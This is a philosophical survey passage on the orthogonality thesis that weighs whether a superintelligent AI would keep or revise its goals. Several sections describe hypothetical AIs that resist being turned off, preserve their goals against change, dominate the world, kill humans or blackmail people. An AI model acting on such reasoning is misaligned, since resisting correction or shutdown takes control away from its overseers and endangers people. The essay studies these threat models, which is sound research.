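By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Joan and Ned can be equally intelligent in this sense, although one wants their sister to live and the other wants her to die. Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to cover having sensible ends as well. He took no side on whether Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference is irrational, and needed only the weaker claim that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent.

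He also had a practical motive. To predict what a system will do, we need to know what it is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving things. Whether its behaviour is prudent or morally justified is a separate question, and a system whose behaviour is neither could still be very powerful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, similarly points out that defining "intelligent" to exclude anything devoted to paperclips wouldn't stop such a machine from making them.

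Armstrong would have preferred the word "efficiency", which has fewer connotations. He observes that it sounds plausible for all rational beings to arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous for all "superefficient algorithms" to perform the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

Even if intelligence is defined as skill at pursuing any goal, the thesis is not trivial and could be false. Perhaps nothing can become very good at predicting and planning unless it cares about certain things, such as truth or other people. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that critics have mostly attacked something other than the thesis. Dung thinks that to undermine it, they would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving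 abilities.

### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

A critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to believe that making paperclips is pointless, and that this belief would make it stop. If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without a desire, the objection fails. But Bostrom didn't want to rely on Hume, so he described three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

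- **An overriding desire:** the AI has the belief, but also has a standing desire strong enough to outweigh it.
- **A missing belief:** the AI never acquires beliefs of the motivating kind, however intelligent it becomes.
- **An alien design:** the AI has nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but still steers events effectively towards some goal.

The first possibility requires that a desire can outweigh a motivating belief. Someone who thinks that a full understanding of what is right always prevails over desire will not accept it. The third requires that someone could build such an alien system and give it any goal, which Bostrom supposed but didn't show.

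The second possibility fits poorly with the idea of a superintelligence. If people can work out that some goals are pointless, it seems odd that a system far better than people at almost everything could not. Bostrom could answer that a system might predict everything people say about pointless goals without sharing their beliefs. That predictive ability would be enough for intelligence in his sense, but perhaps not for everything else people mean by the word.

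### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about AI depend on using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk such as extinction.

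Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. They quote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as greatly outperforming humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument that switches between two senses of a word is invalid, so they try to repair this one by using the same sense in both premises.

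Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including for ethical reasons. A man raised to count sand could decide that there was more to life, and they ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the premise would then hold for only one part of what the superintelligence can do.

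Müller and Cannon find the first premise doubtful if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and nobody fears them, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to take into account that it needs electricity, or that it could improve its results by interfering with its opponents. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider *frame*, roughly the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. An adult playing chess with a small child moves to a wider frame when she remembers that they are supposed to be enjoying themselves, and lets the child win.

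Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would have to be like the general to escape human control. They then ask why a system that could rethink its problem so broadly would never ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

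These examples don't quite support that last step. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult loses at chess because she cares more about the child's enjoyment than winning. Both give up one aim for another they already have. A better example would be a general who asked whether her side ought to win the war at all.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a greatly improved Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Defenders of the standard argument supposedly have to allow it the first four:

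- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- It will have a better chance of achieving its goals if it dominates the world.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

They supposedly have to deny it the other ten, including the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this division is arbitrary.

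### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A system that is good enough at finding means to its ends will consider whatever affects those ends, so a chess-playing system can reason about electricity supplies and human psychology without a second kind of intelligence. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

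He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since people can. He is unsure how often it would do so and expects it would rarely change the goal, because the change would usually be a loss by the standard of its present goal.

Häggström's reply to the list of thoughts first separates two meanings of "accessible". A claim is *weakly* accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. Häggström holds that any claim people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. The claim may not be strongly accessible to it, because greater intelligence makes it harder to accept a falsehood. For example, a very intelligent system would be less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

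One thought the Go program supposedly cannot have is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström interprets "negative utility" by the program's own goal, so it means winning fewer games. If everything else is equal, including the number of games won, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero. The claim is therefore false on this reading, and the program rejects it because it is intelligent. He responds in the same way to the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

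We can extend his method to other thoughts on the list:

| Thought | Müller and Cannon's classification | Its truth if "better" means "better for winning at Go" |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Accessible | True |
| Killing all humans has negative utility, other things equal | Not accessible | False |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal | Not accessible | False |
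| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | Not accessible | False |
| Dominating the world may cause suffering | Not accessible | True, and no value word is needed to state it |
| Some goals are better than others | Not accessible | True, since a player that aims to win will usually win more |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Not accessible | Often true, since conflicting goals could cost it games |

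Häggström discusses only the first three. The last three suggest that Müller and Cannon misjudge which thoughts their opponents can allow an AI to have. A program planning to dominate the world would plan badly if it couldn't foresee that people would suffer and resist. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can let it have that thought, along with any other that helps it succeed.

Dung goes further, arguing that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than any philosopher at answering questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about doing what it ought to do. It might not want to reconsider its goal, even though it would be able to.

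### Where each side assumes what it needs to prove

Müller and Cannon argue that because people revise their goals, a generally intelligent machine could be expected to do so too. This follows only if people revise their goals because they are intelligent, and there are other explanations. As Müller and Cannon mention, people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. An AI that wanted both paperclips and forests might likewise make fewer paperclips to save the forests, without judging either goal by an independent standard. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no such conflict to resolve.

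Müller and Cannon need two further claims to show that this second AI would also reconsider. The first is that some goals are better than others whatever the agent wants, which subjectivists about reasons deny. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise this and act on it. An objectivist can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, Parfit could think that Petra has a reason to care about Tuesday's pain without expecting her to discover that reason by becoming better at planning.

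Müller and Cannon consider a defender who says that any goal is as good as any other. They think such a person could call extinction a "risk" only according to their own ethics, and couldn't discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses ethical positions almost every day. Bostrom's defence doesn't need the relativist claim, since he allowed that there might be objective moral facts that a superintelligence would not respond to.

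Häggström's reading of "negative utility" also makes an assumption. If killing everyone is bad whatever the Go program wants, the program is missing a truth, rather than avoiding a falsehood, when it rejects the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström anticipates this objection and offers a reply that doesn't depend on his reading. Suppose "negative utility" means a fall in the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. The program could then agree with the claim and kill everyone anyway, because it only cares about Go. This reply is better, but it assumes that the program could accept a claim about what is bad without being moved by it, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

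The same problem appears in Häggström's exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a very intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't decide that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal could never have been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. By that standard, nothing a system did could show that reflecting on what is worthwhile had changed its final goal, because we would redescribe the original goal each time. Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that final goals can be stable in the way his theory requires.

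Even so, Häggström has the stronger case on equivocation. He only needs one sense of "intelligence" on which both premises are plausible, and skill at predicting and planning across every subject that people deal with seems to be one. A system with that skill could understand its power supply and the people who might turn it off, so the first premise is no less plausible than before. It could also plan without asking whether its goal was worthwhile, just as Ned can work out how to kill his sister without asking whether he should. Such a system has to consider the questions whose answers would help it achieve its goal and can ignore the rest, so the line between them is not arbitrary.

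This answers the charge that the argument must be invalid, but it doesn't show that the second premise is true. If the skill can't exist without some tendency to question one's own goals, Müller and Cannon would be right, though for a reason they haven't established. They conclude modestly that they could be wrong somewhere and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Whether such an agent is possible, likely or fully rational

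Suppose a superintelligent AI cares about people's experiences on every day except Tuesday. Someone might claim that such an AI could exist, that anyone is likely to build it, or that it would be fully rational. People have defended or attacked all three claims under the name of the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom asserted only the first. He added in a footnote that even if we knew how to build the intelligence, giving it a goal of our choice might not be easy.

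Armstrong has a good argument that such agents are possible. He imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Engineers could connect the oracle to a much simpler AI with any goal. The simpler AI would query the oracle about each available action and choose the one that served its goal best. Together the two would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. In our example, the simpler AI would add up people's experiences from Wednesday to Monday and leave out the rest.

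Someone who rejects this argument would have to say that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would stop giving accurate answers when it disapproved of how they were used. But an oracle that disapproved of things would have aims of its own, and Armstrong's oracle only has to predict. He points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can have only certain goals must explain why it would lose that ability if its goals were different.

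Arbital's simpler argument is that if rich aliens paid us for every paperclip we made, we could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so it seems able to answer them equally well. Arbital distinguishes the weak thesis that such an agent is possible from the strong thesis that it need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires.

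The payment argument supports the strong form only if pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder for a mind than pursuing it for money. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone should be 99 per cent confident of this for an agent that had to be as efficient as any other. He suspected that if some goals were incompatible with high efficiency, human values were much more likely than paperclips to be among them. If the thesis is false, that might therefore be bad for people.

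Whether anyone is likely to build an AI with bad goals depends on how people build AI. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that writers defend the claim that intelligence and motivation *could* vary independently, and then proceed as if we should *expect* them to be almost unrelated. This is a fair complaint about anyone who does it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful. It takes the thesis to be that a system's capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. On this version, if most goals would give a capable agent a reason to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deploying one that it won't seek power.

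Several critics argue that bad or bizarre goals are improbable even if they are possible:

- *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved in organisms that learned what they needed to know in order to survive and flourish. This may explain why evolved minds have the values they do, but Bostrom had already accepted that evolved aliens would probably share some of our motives. A critic still has to show that the link holds for machines with a different origin.
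- Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. A system with very wide abilities would then tend to have moral sensitivity as well. Dung answers that a system can be sensitive to moral considerations without being motivated by them.
- The post *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality costs too much to be the default, so that real systems will be more or less specialised. If so, developers may not be able to swap one goal for another as freely as the graph suggests. But the goals that came with the cheaper designs could still be bad ones.

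Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score as highly as possible on a reward function that its developers specify. Developers can train systems to do very well on many different reward functions, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have moved in circles to collect rewards indefinitely instead of playing as their developers intended. Dung treats the reward function as fixing the system's goal, in a thin sense of "goal" that only describes patterns of behaviour. He leaves open whether training on more or less any reward function could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

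The AI that ignores Tuesdays could be possible even if nobody ever builds it, but nothing in this evidence makes it likely. Its designers would gain nothing from the exception, and it is hard to see how ordinary training would produce one by accident.

Whether it would be fully rational depends on the older dispute about Petra. On Parfit's view it would be irrational however well it planned, while on Street's it need not be if its values were coherent. Measuring its abilities wouldn't help us choose between these views. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which uses "wisdom" for what governs the choice of what to optimise, notes that most working definitions of artificial general intelligence are about capability, not goals. A company could therefore build an AI that met such a definition but that Parfit would not call rational.

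The blogger who started the forum thread may be right that indifference to Tuesdays is irrational. But to predict that an advanced AI would abandon it, he also needs to show that better prediction and planning would make a system respond to reasons against its own goals.

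## Whether an advanced AI would reason its way to better terminal values

The blogger who wrote *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* expected a superintelligence to work out that paperclips aren't worth making, much as he expected a fully rational hedonist to work out that Tuesday's pain is as bad as Wednesday's. His argument has three premises:

1. A very capable AI would reason well in general, and not only about means to its ends.
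2. Good reasoning can discover that some terminal values are mistaken.
3. An agent that discovers this about its own terminal values will stop pursuing them.

The blogger was unsure of his conclusion, giving moral realism a probability of about 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent. His argument needs moral realism, so these figures suggest that, if realism is true, he put the chance that a superintelligence would find the moral truth and act on it at roughly 59 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.85). A commenter observed that he wasn't really denying that almost any combination of intelligence and values could exist. The disagreement was about how probable the bad ones are.

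### Whether a capable AI would reason well about everything

The blogger supported the first premise with the usual account of how AI would become dangerous, in which a system quickly becomes generally intelligent instead of collecting separate skills. He thought such a system would reason well about morality too. He said that expecting it to reason well only about means was like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. He added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could talk about morality as coherently as about other subjects.

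He also argued that people who say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser can just as easily imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. A few clever creationists come close to this, but nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution.

*Architectural Wisdom* argues against a similar claim, that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. It grants that smarter systems, on average, take better account of distant consequences and the people affected. But language models still flatter their users, make things up and give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, even though they are far more capable than they were three years ago. This is weak evidence against the first premise, because a fault can persist while becoming rarer. It does suggest that some faults go away slowly as general ability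 improves.

Defenders of orthogonality can still accept the first premise by separating skill at moral reasoning from goals, as Dung does. The other two premises are harder to defend.

### Whether moral truths are like mathematical ones

An AI that took over the world would have to know calculus. It would also know modal facts, which are facts about what is possible or necessary, such as that no bachelor can be married. The blogger pointed out that nobody can see or touch these facts, and asked why an AI that could discover them couldn't discover moral facts.

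Chappell replied that this depends on whether procedural rationality is enough for modal knowledge. It may be enough if false modal claims are always incoherent. Believing in a married bachelor, for example, is a contradiction that careful reasoning will expose. False moral views don't seem incoherent, so careful reasoning may not correct them.

Chappell compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible system. Everyone starts somewhere on the web, and reasoning takes them towards greater coherence, usually to a centre near where they began. Nothing visible sets the true system apart from its coherent rivals. Reasoning is still worthwhile, since an incoherent system can't be true, but Chappell thought that the truth might be forever out of reach from most starting points. He is a moral realist, and he trusts his moral beliefs because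 of where he started, not because he is intelligent.

A second difference between mathematics and morality is that an AI has a reason to find its mathematical errors whatever its goal is. An AI that got its calculus wrong would design bad factories and make fewer paperclips. But if Petra is mistaken about Tuesdays, her mistake never makes her predictions less accurate or her plans less effective.

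*Against Coercion* (2026) compares morality with mathematics from a realist position. If a proof is correct, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result, and on a realist view they might discover the same moral values too. But a proof only settles a question for those who accept its axioms. Petra doesn't accept that pain matters whatever day of the week it falls on, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove this to her from her other beliefs.

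The blogger answered that reasoning lets us grasp deep new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs we already have, so someone who at first saw nothing wrong with Tuesday indifference could realize on reflection that it was irrational. People do sometimes have this experience, but Street thought about the case for a long time and came to the opposite view. The second premise supports a prediction about AI only if reflection leads towards the truth from most starting points, including ones no human has ever had.

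An AI coming to agree with us also wouldn't be enough to verify the prediction. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) notes that if people and an AI agree about a few moral claims, either side could still be badly mistaken. GPT-4's coherent talk about morality is even weaker evidence, because the model learned from human writing and would tend to repeat what people say.

### The parallel with human evolution

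The blogger also defended the second premise by arguing that evolution shaped people to reproduce but gave them general reasoning abilities, which they used to discover moral truths, including that Tuesday indifference is irrational. An AI trained for some other purpose might do the same.

Tuesday indifference is a poor example, though. Evolution gave people a dislike of pain that doesn't depend on the day of the week, so people who reject the attitude are agreeing with their instincts. The blogger's post has better examples, such as people who overcome a disgust they decide is unreliable. But they usually overcome it because they care about something else, such as the people their disgust leads them to mistreat, and an AI with a single goal has no other value to appeal to.

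The commenter who raised the point about probability thought that even if there were no moral facts, understanding might improve a creature's values, as when someone turns against slavery by imagining it. But he also thought that the more obvious a moral truth is, the less extra intelligence should matter. It's hard to imagine anyone so ignorant that they would need to learn more before objecting to turning everyone into paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser would know what people lose by dying long before it became superintelligent.

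### Whether education improves people's goals

The blogger's post opens with a remark from *Why am I not terrified of AI?* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts it can't regard education as a way to make people morally better, since they must think knowledge is good for people who share their values and ignorance is better for everyone else. Aaronson believes education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening their sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery.

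He therefore accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with extraordinary minds care mostly about heroin. But he thinks such a mismatch between intelligence and goals is rare unless somebody has tried to create it.

Education could have had these good effects without changing anyone's terminal values. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and correcting those beliefs would have weakened their case even if their terminal values stayed the same. A commenter on another posting of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* suggested that many failures of cooperation come from stupidity, not only malice. He had never supposed that college made students more ethical, but he thought the idea was worth testing.

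Aaronson also describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. But the Nazis had driven many of the best scientists out of Europe because they were Jewish, so the fact that these scientists worked for the Allies tells us little about whether intelligence had improved their goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about the book of the same name, Aaronson wrote that the least he could do was update his views, since he had failed to see as far ahead as the book's authors. He also announced a debate about orthogonality with one of them, Nate Soares.

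### Whether moral knowledge would change what an AI pursues

Häggström lists three things that must all be true if intelligence is to force an AI to be moral:

- **Moral realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Moral cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.)
- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

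Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The blogger's second premise depends on the first two conditions, and the third depends on the last. Häggström doubts the Tall Order is true, but he accepts that if it is, we should expect a paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips.

The third condition is necessary because a belief about what is right may not motivate an agent. The Go program, for example, could agree that killing everyone was bad and do it anyway. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* offers the Tuesday case as a counterexample. The blogger argues that a fully rational person wouldn't have Tuesday indifference, so a fully rational AI wouldn't care only about paperclips. In the comments, yefreitor called it circular to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be rational in this sense, because the orthogonality thesis denies exactly that.

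*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) also treats the link between belief and motivation as the weak point in arguments of this kind, but it disputes Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire could outweigh a moral belief. It argues that if moral beliefs move people at all, they should move them very strongly, because a moral belief provides a decisive reason to act. This doesn't follow. A smoker may be convinced that she has decisive reason to stop, want to stop, and still light another cigarette. The blogger would say that she is weak-willed and that a fully rational AI would not be. However, a paperclip maximiser that ignores morality isn't weak-willed in her way, because it is doing what it set out to do.

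Dung's 2024 paper considers a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Combined with moral realism and the claim that we can know moral truths, this view seems to imply that a superintelligence must be at least somewhat moral.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

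Dung argues that even the strong view gives little reassurance. Critics of internalism point to amoralists, people who understand morality very well but feel no urge to act on it. An amoralist could be an ethics professor who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she uses "ought" to report what other people call obligatory. They would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so their view doesn't rule out that outcome.

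This makes it much harder to meet the Tall Order's further requirement that any sufficiently intelligent agent can have genuine moral knowledge, though it doesn't refute the Tall Order. If genuine moral judgement includes being motivated by it, skill at prediction and argument can't be enough, since the amoral professor has that skill without the motivation. A defender of the Tall Order has to explain why intelligence would also supply that motivation.

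One proposal is that an AI could discover better values through its own feelings. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the philosopher David Pearce's view that pleasure and pain reveal a scale of value built into the world. On this view, any advanced AI that could introspect on its own pleasure and pain would automatically discover what is good and bad. The blogger similarly thought that once a paperclip maximiser had felt pleasure, it would see that pleasure was more worth having than paperclips. He admitted that an AI might not be conscious, but thought that it might work out the value of consciousness without experiencing it, or try to become conscious because people spoke so highly of it.

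Petra is a difficulty for this proposal because she feels her Tuesday pains but gives them no weight. Pearce would have to say either that she is impossible as described or that she has failed to notice what her pain reveals. In the second case, an AI that felt pain could also fail to notice it.

### The paperclip maximiser's choice

The case for expecting an AI to keep its terminal values is that it would judge any alternatives by the values it already has. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström points out that it needs a standard of "better" to answer. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to.

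Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make 10²⁰ of them if it keeps that goal, and perhaps 1,000 if it switches to restoring wetlands. It judges both options by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. Its reasoning contains no mistake, and a more intelligent machine would only estimate the two numbers more accurately. This is why Bostrom and others expect almost any capable agent to preserve its goals.

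Dung considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them, and gives two replies. The first is that a person's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This reply is doubtful, since people value many other things for their own sake. The second is that AI systems may differ from people, because developers can set an AI's goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning. This reply is more plausible, though it depends on how developers build the system.

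This argument has the same circularity that Häggström admitted in his answer to Lindenfors. If the Tall Order is true, no sufficiently intelligent agent has a stable goal by which it judges all others, because learning what is right would give it a new standard. So the comparison of paperclip totals shows what an agent would do if its present goal governed all its choices, but not that a superintelligence would be such an agent.

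Armstrong has an argument that avoids some of this circularity. If all superintelligences built by people ended up with the same morality, anyone who tried to build one with a different goal would fail, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. A criminal gang, for example, could never build a superintelligence to serve the gang. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. A believer in the Tall Order could reply that it is no stranger than being unable to build a great engineer who can't do arithmetic, but we can explain why an engineer needs arithmetic, and nobody has given a comparable explanation of why a planner needs to care about what is right.

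### When changing a goal serves it

A paperclip maximiser could sometimes get more paperclips by giving up its goal of maximising them. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt that goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain.

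| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | Keep |
| The ultimatum | About 0 | 10¹⁷ | Switch |

The captor can read the machine's source code, so the machine can't pretend to obey. Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under a newer one, functional decision theory. Its supporters developed it partly to protect agents from blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that is certain to refuse.

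Voluntary changes can also pay, according to Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, who give three conditions that probably cover most cases:

- The AI expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

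In one of their examples, an AI wants Alice to be nice and promises to reward her if she is. With some invented numbers, the AI gets 90 paperclips if she is nice and it rewards her, 100 if she is nice and it doesn't, and 20 if she is mean. Once she has been nice, the AI will prefer 100 paperclips to 90 and break its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 20. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, breaking this one would be worth only 50 to it, and keeping it would be worth 90. Alice can then trust the AI, which ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 20.

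The need for allies could change an AI's values much further. Miller and his co-authors describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To guarantee their good faith, each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser had good reasons for each step, but it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was worse by its original standard.

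The effect depends on competition. An AI much stronger than everyone around it would not need to please anyone and would keep its goal. One with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. Miller and colleagues think that many equally matched AIs fighting for survival might all abandon nearly everything they had cared about and converge on much the same values, the ones that best helped them survive. Miller and colleagues take this to refute a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. Their argument does not refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

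None of this supports the blogger's second premise. The captured machine gives in to a threat; it doesn't discover that ecosystems are worth preserving. A captor with the opposite preferences could have used the same method to turn a machine that valued ecosystems into one that made paperclips.

The same paper mentions a kind of case closer to what the blogger had in mind. An AI might want as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then learn that heaven doesn't exist. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, because the goal refers to something that isn't in the agent's improved picture of the world. The AI would have to revise or abandon its goal, much as Hume's longing for a fruit stopped when he learned that it wasn't delicious. An AI that ignored Tuesdays might face a smaller crisis when it learned about time zones, but it could define Tuesday by Greenwich time and keep its goal.

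### Several possible end points

Häggström, prompted by Armstrong, suggests imagining all possible goals as points in a space. An AI that reflects on its goal and revises it moves from one point to another, and may eventually reach a stable point, where further reflection changes nothing. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost every point could be stable. If the Tall Order is true, only one is, or perhaps a few that differ in how they break moral ties. There might also be no stable points, in which case the AI's goal would keep changing forever.

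Between these extremes, there could be a limited number of stable sets of terminal values, each of which an AI would drift towards if its starting values were close enough. Developers would then have to find out which of these sets were good and give the AI starting values that led to one of them. They would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but more than the Tall Order does.

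Chappell's web is a picture of this kind, and Parfit's man illustrates it. If he could rewrite his values on a Monday, he would choose to become like Petra. Petra would see no reason to change, and neither would an ordinary hedonist who cares about every day. So at least two of these positions are stable by their own standards, and the man would reason his way to the worse one.

An AI that reasons about its values might conclude that nothing matters. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* suggests that education often teaches people to question their aims, and that nihilism, if true, may become more apparent as intelligence increases. An AI that became a nihilist could do almost anything, because no goal would be rationally required of it.

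Armstrong asks why people who expect AIs' goals to escape their designers' control also expect those goals to converge. Accidents and faulty engineering could just as well leave different AIs with different goals. Someone who thinks that reflection would lead AIs to the same goals needs an argument for that, as well as an argument that designers won't get the goals they wanted.

### Whether learned systems can separate values from intelligence

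The paperclip maximiser's goal and intelligence are separate parts of its design. In August 2026, Francis Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence can't work this way, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

His argument starts from the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary life offers far more possibilities than chess, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them from the start. Heylighen thinks that its values tell it which ones deserve attention. For example, an animal notices food and predators and overlooks most of the background. A system that kept its knowledge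 apart from its values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities.

Language models avoid the problem by continuing a text in ways that are plausible given the human writing they have learned from. Since most authors write what their readers find acceptable, the models learn human values along with human knowledge. Suppose someone asks a very intelligent language model to design a system for maximising paperclip production, and paperclips could be made out of flesh. Heylighen thinks there is zero chance it would propose using people, because nothing in ordinary human thinking makes this a plausible next step. Thousands of learned judgements about what is sensible, useful and decent jointly determine the steps of the plan, rather than a single goal.

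The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs ways to decide what to consider, but these need not be terminal values. A good chess program aims only to win, and it can ignore most of the 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves because it has learned which positions look promising. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn that electricity supplies are usually relevant to making paperclips and that poetry usually isn't.

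The point about language models is stronger, but "zero" is an overstatement. Human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and the memoirs of tyrants, so a model that can continue any text has plausibly also learned how cruel people think. Heylighen worries that an AI trying to save its user from being fired might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this with further training, but that training would be unnecessary if the model's learned sense of decency reliably excluded wicked steps. The values a model picks up may also be muddled. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many models' internal representations of moral, grammatical and economic value are too closely correlated.

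If Heylighen is right, language models have fairly good values because they inherited them from people, not because they reasoned their way to them. His argument therefore supports optimism about such systems but not the blogger's second premise. A model trained on the writings of people like Petra might just as easily pick up her indifference to Tuesdays.

But his account weakens the argument for goal preservation. The paperclip maximiser could compare its options because it had a single number to maximise. The kind of AI that Heylighen describes, and that Aaronson also expects, has many vague and conflicting values and no such number. When its values conflict, it has to decide which to give up or revise, and it can't do so just by asking which choice serves its present goal. It therefore seems more likely than a paperclip maximiser to change its values by reflection, though how it would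 change them depends on the mixture it starts with.

### Whether better values would be safe for people

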